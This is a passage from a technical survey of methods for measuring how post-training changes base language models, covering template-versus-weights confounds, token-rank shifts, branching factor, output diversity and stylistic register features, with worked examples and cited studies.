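A fair comparison needs a rule, fixed in advance, for counting broken or incoherent output. If 40 of 100 base-model replies are gibberish and 12 of the others contain a disclaimer, the disclaimer rate is 12% of all replies or 20% of the readable ones. Both figures are correct, but reporting only the second hides how often the base model failed to give a readable reply. Exclusions can also affect which models are compared. Shapira and colleagues read probabilities instead of sampling text, and dropped any pair in which either model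 gave valid answers less than 80% of the probability on average. This protects the measurement, but it leaves only base models that already handle the task's format. The results should include the number of exclusions on each side.

### Weights and template as separate variables

The most common design compares a base model on plain text with an assistant model in its chat template. The model and the input format both change, so separating their effects requires testing all four combinations. The numbers in this table are invented percentages of replies that end by offering more help.

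| Invented data | Plain text | Chat template | Effect of template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 4 | 14 | +10 |
| Assistant weights | 30 | 70 | +40 |
| Effect of weights | +26 | +56 | |

Averaged over both formats, the assistant weights add 41 points, and averaged over both sets of weights, the template adds 25. The interaction is the amount by which the template's effect depends on the weights:

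$$I=(70-30)-(14-4)=30$$

The usual comparison, between the base model without the template (4) and the assistant with it (70), gives a difference of 66 points. Of these, 26 come from the weights alone, 10 from the template alone and 30 from the two together. If the base model were not also tested with the template, the last two parts would merge into a single 40. A researcher could not tell whether the template elicits assistant-like behaviour from any model or triggers behaviour that only the assistant model has learned.

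The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in rates or odds. The template multiplies the base model's odds by 3.9 and the assistant's by 5.4, so most of the interaction disappears on the odds scale. Reporting both scales is useful when rates are close to 0 or 100%.

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, applied three of the four combinations to eight pairs of open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered ten prompts about itself, ten times each in every condition. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each reply contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just a language model" and whether it used experiential language such as "I feel". All eight assistant models gave more disclaimers and used less experiential language with the template than without it. For example, when asked what it feels like to be itself,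 Gemma 2 9B's assistant model said with the template that it has no feelings, but without the template it wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me".

Šekrst ran the same three combinations on other measures, as did Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues used 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, which are wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 0.95 per token.

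| Measure | Base weights, plain text | Assistant weights, plain text | Assistant weights, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers (Maczan) | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Experiential language (Maczan) | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Speaks of itself as an AI (Šekrst) | 1.8% | 5.2% | 33.8% |
| Confident errors, Mistral-7B (Huang and colleagues) | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Confident errors, LLaMA-3-8B (Huang and colleagues) | 18 | 108 | 637 |
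| Confident errors, Qwen3-8B (Huang and colleagues) | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Maczan calls the template a switch, but the weights made a larger difference to disclaimers, 24 points against 17. Experiential language fell slightly between the two outer columns, from 5.5% to 1%, but comparing only those columns hides two larger, opposing effects. The new weights almost tripled the rate, and the template then reduced it to nearly zero.

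In Šekrst's model, the template accounts for nearly all of the change. The effect of DPO also depends on the template. DPO halved the share of yes answers to direct questions inside the template, from 25.2% to 12.4%, but only reduced it from 27.2% to 26.0% on plain text. These answers are self-descriptions, and whether they reflect the model's dispositions is a separate question.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights account for most of the rise in confident errors. Their counts support this only when compared as ratios. For LLaMA-3-8B, the new weights multiplied the errors by 6.0, and the template then multiplied them by 5.9. But the weights added 90 errors, while the template added 529.

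None of these three studies put the base model in the template, so none can measure the interaction between model and format. Shapira and colleagues ran all four combinations, testing how well each model's probabilities predicted people's choices in bargaining and other games. With each model in its usual format, the base model predicted better in 9.7 comparisons for every one in which the assistant did. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 with both models on plain text and 5.3 to 1 with both in the template. The base models' advantage therefore comes from the weights, though the usual comparison made it look larger.

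*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5: the difference had the same direction in both formats but not the same size. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) ran every checkpoint in both formats and measured how firmly each model held to an answer. The format made little difference for the Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 assistants, but the Qwen2.5 and Mistral assistants were clearly firmer with the template. An adjustment worked out on one model family therefore can't be applied to another.

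A template may also contain more than turn markers. Qwen2.5's template adds a system message calling the model a helpful assistant when the user doesn't supply one. This message may cause part of any template effect in that family, and a run with an empty system message would show how much.

### Base models that already write like assistants

All of this assumes that the base model doesn't already behave like an assistant, which is doubtful for recent models. Early evidence came in 2024, when three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat models built on them. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The count relied on stock openings such as "I cannot" and "As an AI", so it may have missed refusals that were worded differently.

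The base models may have refused because their training data included ChatGPT's refusals from the web. Two of them, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came after ChatGPT's release, and many of their refusals looked much like a chat model's. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while those of Vicuna 7B, the chat model built on it, were long and moralising. Ordinary text therefore seems enough to teach a model to refuse, while the style of an assistant's refusals may come from text written by assistants. The evidence is thin because it comes from only one model, LLaMA 1, which was also a weaker model.

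Pretraining data can also contain assistant-like text from sources other than web chat transcripts. Alibaba has said that it included instruction data in the pretraining of Qwen2 and earlier Qwen models. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset of conversations made from harmful web pages, in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. To vary the data, the paper often replaces the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations. A base model trained on such data has been trained to produce polite refusals without a chat template.

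Šekrst counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs in different training data. It never occurs in the Pile, an older collection of 383 billion tokens. In Dolma, a later collection close to OLMo 2's pretraining data, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens, and in the SFT data about 2,664 times. OLMo 2's base model learned to write as an AI from its pretraining data, but 74% of the cases where it did so came from the one prompt wording that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. At these frequencies, web text seems to teach a small model that AI characters exist without making it usually write as one.

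Larger base models have absorbed more of the assistant style. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Its successor, DeepSeek V3.1 Base, can write in the full assistant style when prompted. Given a single line announcing a conversation between a human and GPT-5, Claude-5 or Grok-5, it wrote step-by-step explanations, praise for users' vague theories and the statement that an AI language model has no feelings. It also wrote a GPT-5 that claimed to be conscious, and many continuations were incoherent. Because the opening line introduced an assistant, these results don't show whether the base model would write this way unprompted.

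In the extreme case, there is no base model to compare with the assistant. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, describes models trained in a single stage on synthetic text that was made from some 58,000 Wikipedia articles and includes questions, answers and reasoning. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. The models follow instructions without SFT or reinforcement learning. Two otherwise identical models, trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs, gave no valid multiple-choice answers until after post-training.

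A small difference between a recent base model and its assistant may therefore mean that post-training changed little, or that pretraining had already produced some of the assistant's behavior. An older base model such as Pythia, trained on the Pile, gives a cleaner reference point but is much less capable. If the developer publishes intermediate checkpoints, as Ai2 does, one from before midtraining is better because it comes from the same training run as the assistant. When the pretraining data is public, researchers can search it for the phrases they plan to count.

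### One checkpoint is one training run

A released model comes from one training run, with one random ordering of the data and one set of choices about when to stop. Ten thousand replies from it give a precise estimate of how that model behaves but don't show how much a second run of the same recipe would differ. A statistical test that treats each reply as independent therefore makes a result look more general than it is. It is better to treat each matched pair of base model and assistant as the unit and calculate one difference per pair.

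Trott and colleagues tested whether the predictions of 41 models change when a character in a story hasn't seen an object being moved. They found a reliable effect in 14 models and none in the other 27, so a study of a single model could have reported either result, depending on the model. Comparing more pairs of base model and assistant helps, but ten pairs from the same family share much of their data and training recipe, so they provide less evidence than ten from different families.

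Most researchers can't repeat pretraining, but they can often repeat SFT, especially with a small model. Three or four SFT runs from the same base model, each with the same data in a different random order, would show how much a measure such as the share of replies that end with an offer of help varies by chance.

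## Measuring the change in next-token probabilities

At every position in a text, a base model and the assistant fine-tuned from it each assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. If the weights are open, researchers can compare these probabilities directly, without a judge model or word counts. The simplest measures record where the assistant picks a different token from the base model, and others record how many tokens remain plausible under the assistant.

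### Counting shifted tokens

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure that later studies have reused. The assistant model first answers a question, always choosing its most likely token. At each position in the answer, the researcher gives the base model the question and the answer up to that point, then looks up how the base model ranks the assistant's next token. The position is unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

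Suppose a user asks what tiramisu is, and the assistant's reply is ten tokens long, including the end-of-turn token. The ranks here are invented.

| Position | Assistant's token | Rank in the base model | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure | 58 | Shifted |
| 2 | ! | 1 | Unshifted |
| 3 | Tiramisu | 3 | Marginal |
| 4 | is | 1 | Unshifted |
| 5 | an | 1 | Unshifted |
| 6 | Italian | 1 | Unshifted |
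| 7 | coffee | 2 | Marginal |
| 8 | dessert | 1 | Unshifted |
| 9 | . | 1 | Unshifted |
| 10 | end-of-turn token | 900 | Shifted |

Six positions are unshifted, two are marginal, and two, the opening and the stop (last row), are shifted. A base model that has never trained on the end-of-turn token will rank it low even where it would have ended an ordinary document, so a study should report the stop separately.

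On 1,000 questions, Lin and colleagues found that 77.7% of the tokens from Llama-2-7B's chat model were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which were trained with SFT only, gave similar results. The tokens that often shifted were "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and the beginning of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. In one example, the answer "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were unshifted. Shifts became rarer later in the reply. Soon after the fifth token, the base model ranked the assistant's choice better than fifth on average.

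The same group then tried to get assistant-like replies without any training by giving base models a system message and three example exchanges in an assistant's style. On their 1,000-question test, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat.

### What the count misses

The procedure compares the two models only on text the assistant wrote. In the example, the base model ranks "Italian" first after "Sure! Tiramisu is an", but on its own it might have continued with a second question and never described the dessert. Also having the base model write text and the assistant rank its tokens would show how the assistant treats text it would not have produced.

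Small disagreements also compound. If they occurred at random, two models that agreed on 77.7% of tokens would write the same ten-token reply only 8% of the time ($0.777^{10}\approx 0.08$). Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, measured how much a few tokens can matter. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' distributions, $p$ and $q$, at each position:

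$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and $\log 2$, or about 0.69, when they have no token in common. The base model wrote each solution, but the trained model chose the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The base model then continued from that token.

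The base model alone solved 8.2% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. With an average of 38 tokens per solution substituted from the trained model, less than 4% of the text, it solved over 25%, about as many as the trained model. In the reverse experiment, substituting 29 tokens from the base model lowered the trained model's score from 25.5% to below 8.3%. Even the first few substitutions had a measurable effect. Most of the base model's substituted tokens were plausible in context, and many would seem interchangeable to a human reader. A low count of shifted tokens therefore doesn't prove that behaviour changed little, though the experiment concerned mathematics and didn't measure how much one opening word changes the register of a reply.

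Ranks also hide changes in confidence. In the earlier temperature example, the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, while the assistant gives them 90% and 10%. The same token ranks first in both, so the position counts as unshifted, even though the other token is now only a quarter as likely. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does reflect this change, with a value of about 0.06.

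### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues' counts seemed to support the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (2023) had proposed earlier that year. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, while "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to make an assistant, so the LIMA project collected 1,000 prompts and responses. The prompts were varied, but the responses all had the style of a helpful AI assistant.

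*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on the LIMA examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, either grade-school math or questions that take several steps of reasoning. The task-specific models did far better on their own tasks, so learning an assistant's style had not brought out everything the base model could do. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that 1,000 worked problems are too few to teach arithmetic, so the models must have used skills from pretraining. Whether the result contradicts the hypothesis depends largely on what counts as a capability, which the hypothesis's original wording doesn't settle.

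### Following instructions without instruction tuning

Hewitt and colleagues tested how little training it takes to turn a base model into one that replies. They first tried response tuning, which is SFT with the instruction left blank in every example, so the model learns to predict responses such as recipes, letters and explanations after an empty user turn. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B this way on 1,030 LIMA responses, and a second copy on the same responses with their instructions. A judge model compared the two models' replies to new instructions, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The response-tuned model had a win rate of 43.3% against the instruction-tuned model, compared with 2.4% for the untrained base model. With OLMo-7B-Feb2024, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

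The ranking test described earlier suggests an explanation. Llama-2-7B's base model passed it on 80.4% of pairs, so training that makes assistant-like responses more probable in general can bring the right one to the top without teaching the model which response goes with which request. The researchers also checked whether the model was learning this connection from responses that restate the question, which make up slightly less than 10% of the LIMA set. After they removed most of these restatements, response-tuned OLMo still had a 43.3% win rate.

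A model can follow general instructions even when it is fine-tuned on only one narrow kind of response. Llama-2-7B models trained only on mathematics problems, poems, Python snippets or recipes won between 14.6% and 23.7% of comparisons on general instructions. When asked how US states got their names, the poetry model explained the names in prose. The mathematics model also gave an ordinary answer, but it tended to end its replies with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data do. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which answered almost everything with chess moves and won only 2.1% of comparisons.

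In the last experiment, they left the base model's weights alone and multiplied its probabilities by those of a small hand-written model:

$$p_a(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)},\qquad p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)\propto e^{\,r(w,x)}$$

Here $w$ is a possible next token, $x$ is the text so far, $r$ is the total score that the rules give $w$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The first rule steadily raises the score of the end-of-sequence token as the reply gets longer. The second adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the scores of 15 tokens. For example, it lowers the scores of "I", "We" and "Should", which the base model tended to use in mistaken refusals. The third penalises any token that the reply already contains. If the base model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 1%, the first rule gives it a score of +4, and all other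 scores are 0, the rule multiplies the token's weight by about 55 and raises its probability to 36%.

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned counterpart. Its win rate fell to 14.3% without the word-repetition rule, 16.3% without the 15 token changes, and 10.4% without the rising chance of ending. The ending rule therefore contributed most, although it is the simplest. The researchers tuned the rules by hand on separate questions, and considered only one of the three replies they printed really good. A few crude changes can produce recognisable replies, but ordinary SFT on about a thousand examples adds the difference between 24.4% and 50%, the win rate at which the two models would be equal.

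### The hypothesis restated as program length

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the disputed terms with a quantity. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program may use a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity of task $T$ at score $\delta$ is

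$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Without a language model, a program that solves 90% of grade-school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle ordinary English. With a language model, it might consist of a short script and a prompt, a set of small weight changes, or some compressed training examples. In this framework, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that a pretrained model makes the shortest program much shorter for many difficult tasks. Program length thus provides a common measure for comparing earlier arguments, whether they relied on few examples, few changed parameters or a clever prompt.

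No method can compute the true minimum, so the researchers measured the shortest programs they could find, which give an upper limit on it. They tested SmolLM3 3B and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3 on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes gave strong results on some of these tasks.

Pretraining made strong scores reachable, but getting a pretrained model to its best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. In this sense the critics are right that post-training contributes substantially, even if it builds on what the model gained in pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no program length below which a change counts as superficial. Olmo 3's midtraining also included instruction data, which may make the programs for it shorter than those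 for a model trained on ordinary text.

Program length measures how much information is needed to change a model, and a large change in behaviour can require little information. The instruction "Always agree with the user." is only 27 bytes long, but a model that followed it would behave very differently. So a short program is not evidence that only the model's style changed.

### Token shifts after SFT and after reinforcement learning

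Lin and colleagues studied chat models from 2023. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied the same rank test to models trained on synthetic reasoning problems with either SFT or GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Olmo 3's final stage builds on.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

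After SFT, the shifted tokens included many words from the task descriptions, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid". After GRPO, they were more often words for calculation, such as "count" and "sum", though this list comes from very few positions. The SFT figures resemble Lin and colleagues' results but measure something else. The starting models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At least the last had already been post-trained, so the table shows the effect of additional reasoning training, not the whole change from base model to assistant.

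Meng and colleagues found the same contrast starting from a base model, Qwen2.5-32B. After reinforcement learning with SimpleRL, more than 98% of positions had almost no divergence from the base model. The share was still above 83% after DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger updates and has no penalty for drift. SFT changed many more positions, spread over the whole reply. Reinforcement learning changed the beginning most and the end somewhat more than the middle, which fits changes in how replies begin, format the answer and end. Even where the two distributions clearly differed, the most likely token after reinforcement learning was among the base model's three most likely tokens over 80% of the time with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL.

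This is probably because in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, so training mostly reinforces choices the model already makes sometimes. In SFT, the model has to learn another writer's wording. But reinforcement learning doesn't always produce sparse shifts. *Rebellious Student* (2026) examined positions where a trained model and its starting model diverged strongly on hard mathematics problems. GRPO kept about 80% of the starting model's top candidates, while RLRT, a method designed to encourage exploration, kept about half of the top 20.

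Training on long written-out reasoning changes next-token probabilities more persistently through a response than chat training does. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, had a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write solutions and checked how often a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model would have picked a different token. The mismatch fell to about 20% early in the solution, then rose again and stayed near 30%. It was concentrated in the first few tokens of each sentence, where the reasoning model wrote "wait", "perhaps" or "alternatively". Size alone doesn't explain the result, because a 1.5B reasoning model matched the 32B one closely throughout. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. Token probabilities can't show whether the difference comes from new information inside the network or from a change in how the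 network turns information into an answer.

### The branching factor

The rank test leaves out how far the assistant's distribution has narrowed. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at an average step. For a prompt $x$ and replies $Y$ of $N$ tokens, it is

$$B(x)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\Big)$$

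where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a model always had twelve equally likely options, the branching factor would be 12. A choice between two tokens at 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67 and counts as 1.96 options. At 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33 and the choice counts as 1.38.

Computing the total entropy would require a sum over every possible reply, so the researchers estimate it from 50 sampled replies per prompt. For short replies, they calculate the entropy at each step and average it. For long ones, they average $-\log p$ over the sampled tokens, which gets close to the average entropy as the reply gets longer.

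In tests on the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training usually reduced the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its value in the base model. The reduction was greatest at the start of the reply, in some cases from 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. The assistants received their chat templates, so these figures include the effects of both the template and the new weights.

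The branching factor also falls as a reply gets longer, in both base models and assistants, so a fair comparison must use the same positions in both models' replies. To find out why it falls, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a reply with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own text. The fall therefore comes from the process of generation. It may also partly explain why Lin and colleagues saw fewer shifts later in a reply, since two models' predictions are more likely to match when few continuations are plausible.

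Another experiment tested whether an assistant-like opening is enough to narrow the range of a base model's likely continuations. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote the reply, but whenever its top token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the base model's branching factor dropped afterwards. This supports the idea that the base model already has narrow, assistant-like continuations available, and that a few stylistic words can lead it into them.

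The OLMo 2 checkpoints made it possible to measure the effect of each training stage separately. On a story-writing task, SFT caused the larger fall in the 7B model, 42.3% compared with 20.5% for DPO. In the 13B model, DPO caused the larger fall, 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. With one task and one training run per size, the reversal could come from model size, details of the recipe or chance.

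A separate set of open checkpoints from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects fits the 7B pattern. SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and PPO each lowered it further to 2.17. An iterative form of DPO, which gathers new preference pairs from the updated model's replies, caused less narrowing.

### Diversity lost at each stage

A low branching factor means few choices per token, but many small choices can still lead to replies with different meanings. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured whole replies from 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints at 7B, on 15 tasks that ranged from mathematics to fiction. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. A separate network turned each answer into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning, and the semantic diversity of $K$ answers is the average distance between pairs:

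$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

Diversity here means the variety among one model's answers, not the similarity between different models. The table gives the average change in diversity at each stage, in percentage points, with the base model set at 100.

| Olmo 3 7B version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
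| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct ended with similar diversity but lost it at different points in training. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the SFT data, which came from fewer sources for Think than for Instruct. Because Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, it raised diversity from 38 to 62, so SFT doesn't always reduce diversity.

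The answers converged more in meaning than in wording. On story prompts, Think's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Counting distinct phrases would have suggested that the model had become more varied. Think and Instruct also wrote better stories, winning over 97% of judged comparisons against the base model. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety on this task but won only about half of its comparisons.

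When the researchers made the Think models answer directly, the answers stayed about as uniform as before, so writing out the reasoning did not cause the narrowing. Accuracy on mathematics fell by 18 to 32%. The researchers sampled every model at temperature 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, so the loss of diversity might be smaller at temperature 1.

Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. On GSM8K, the base model got 56% of answers right and Think got 93%, and a model that stops making varied errors will give more similar answers. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity using only correct answers. 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, the test of precise instructions, and 38% remained on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

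A model's final answers can also converge while its ways of reaching them stay varied. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examined the first calculation in each solution to arithmetic problems. In Olmo 3 7B, the variety of first calculations stayed close to its SFT level through DPO and RLVR, while models that went straight to RLVR lost some workable first steps. This seems to conflict with the high diversity that Karouzos and colleagues found in RL-Zero, but they removed Think's written reasoning before measuring and averaged over many tasks besides mathematics.

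## Measuring the assistant's register in single replies

Counting features in finished replies requires only the text, so it works even for closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, whereas comparing next-token probabilities requires both models' weights. But researchers have to choose which features to count, and studies that chose different ones have reached opposite conclusions about whether post-training creates the way assistants write.

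### Biber's feature counts

Most of this work uses a method that Biber published in 1988. A program tags a text for 67 features, such as second-person pronouns, past-tense verbs and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development"). It turns most counts into rates per 1,000 words and then standardises each rate:

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{s}$$

Here $x$ is the rate in the text, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of that rate across a collection of human texts. Suppose a 400-word reply contains "you" or "your" twelve times, or 30 per 1,000 words. If human texts average 10 with a standard deviation of 14, then $z=(30-10)/14=1.43$.

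Biber found that certain features tend to occur together, and he used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such groups, to reduce the 67 features to six dimensions. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its standardised features:

$$D=\sum_k w_k z_k$$

The first dimension runs from informational to involved writing. Second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs and verbs such as "believe" raise the score, while long words lower it. Suppose the reply's words average 5.1 letters, compared with a human mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Word length then has a $z$ of 1.5. With weights of +1 for the pronouns and −1 for word length, the two features add up to 1.43 − 1.5 = −0.07, which is close to the human average of 0 even though the reply is unusual in both respects. An assistant that addresses the user warmly in dense prose could produce this result, so a study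 should report individual features as well as dimensions.

Rates are also unreliable in short texts. Nieth and colleagues treat 400 tokens as the minimum for stable counts and cut all their texts to about that length. A reply such as "Oh just 6." is far too short to score alone, though a researcher could pool many short replies from the same model.

### Asking models to continue human texts

The best-known comparison of base and assistant models using these features is *Do LLMs write like humans?* by Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They collected 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, speech, blogs and film scripts, and took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first chunk, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared each model's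 text with the second human chunk. After they removed texts for which any model refused or gave an unusable answer, 8,290 remained. As a check, they used a second collection from a large corpus of American English, which had 9,615 texts after the same filtering.

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the results for four of the features that GPT-4o overused most.

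| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate ÷ human rate | Paired Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Leaning on his agility, he dances" | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he lied surprised nobody" | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalisation | "development" | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination | "strength and courage" | 1.9 | 0.81 |

Cohen's $d$ is an effect size. For paired texts, it is usually the average difference within each pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Nominalisations have a lower ratio than "that" clauses but a larger $d$, so GPT-4o's excess of nominalisations is more consistent from text to text.

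All four assistant models used participial clauses at two to five times the human rate and nominalisations at one and a half to two times. The Llama base models stayed much closer to human rates. Model size mattered little. A classifier that attributed each text to one of the six models or to a human was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model. A simple classifier that separated one model's texts from human texts was about 75% accurate for the Llama base models and well over 90% accurate for most of the others. A more flexible classifier did much better than 75% on the base models, so their writing does differ from human writing, but mostly in how features combine.

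Vocabulary showed the same contrast. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as the human writers, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. The base models also had extreme ratios, but these could come from a single faulty text. The Llama 3 8B base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times. A study of word frequencies should therefore also report how many texts contain each word.

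The 8B Instruct model used "continuation" at 52 times the human rate, partly because some of its texts began with "Here is the continuation of the text". That opening is in the turn-taking register, but the task was to continue a text, which is what base models are trained to do. This choice of task is the main limit of the design. The results show that assistant models have difficulty leaving their own style, but not how these models write when they answer a question.

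Milička and colleagues used a similar design with 16 models, on a corpus of contemporary British English and a Czech corpus. Their benchmark allows for the fact that human writers also drift within a text. On the first English dimension, for example, the second part of a human text scored 1.5 points lower on average than the first. For each dimension $d$ they compute

$$b_d=\frac{\text{mean}(v_{\text{human}}-v_{\text{model}})}{\text{SE}(v_{\text{second part}}-v_{\text{first part}})},\qquad B=\sqrt{\sum_d b_d^2}$$

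where $v$ is a text's score on the dimension and SE is a standard error. In English, most models moved towards informational writing and towards explicit reference, which means spelling out what a text refers to instead of relying on the situation. They reproduced the level of narrative fairly well. The best overall score went to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, whose shift was about as large as the difference between two parts of the same human text. Its Instruct version failed completely on some texts, which all ended up near −30 on the first dimension. An average over all texts mixes these failures with whatever smaller shift there was in the rest.

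The models shifted much further in Czech. The best, Claude 3 Opus, scored close to 40, and the worst models in English scored only slightly above 40. The two scales are not quite the same, because the Czech version has eight dimensions instead of six, which tends to raise $B$. The number of texts also matters, because a standard error shrinks as that number grows, so four times as many texts would roughly double $b_d$ for the same shift. No true base model produced usable Czech, so the benchmark can compare base and assistant models only in English.

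The prompt alone also had a large effect on style. When GPT-3.5 Turbo received ChatGPT's long system message instead of a short instruction to continue the text, its style shifted in all genres and came closer to GPT-4's. Some of the apparent effect of post-training may therefore come from a product's system message.

### Asking for a register by description

Nieth and colleagues instead used prompts that describe a situation, such as a writing forum and the story idea another member has posted, and the model has to infer how people write there. They tested seven assistant models on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, fiction and news.

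They treat each text as a point $x$ in a space of 67 standardised features and measure how far the model's texts are from the human ones:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k}(\text{human, human})+\overline{k}(\text{model, model})-2\,\overline{k}(\text{human, model})$$

The function $k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$ gives the similarity of two texts. It is 1 if their features are identical and approaches 0 as the features move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The bar denotes an average over pairs. If similarity averages 0.6 among human texts, 0.7 among the model's texts and 0.6 between the two groups, the result is $0.6+0.7-2\times0.6=0.1$. A model could match the human average on every feature and still score above zero because its texts are too much alike. In four of the five registers, the models' texts did vary less than people's.

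Two human samples of 600 texts rarely differed by more than about 0.0025 on this measure. Every model differed from human writing by more than that in every register, but the ranking of the models varied by register. Qwen models came closest to human conversation, fiction and news, while Apertus 70B, an open Swiss model, came closest on academic writing and how-to articles. In conversation, all the models used a less involved style than people. In nearly every case they overused participial clauses and nominalisations, as Reinhart and colleagues had found with a different kind of prompt.

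Without base models, the framework can't show how much of this comes from post-training. For the fiction prompts, it also can't measure stock openings, which are part of the turn-taking register, because the researchers began the assistant's turn with "Certainly, here is my answer:" and measured only the text that followed.

### The dispute over the "AI voice"

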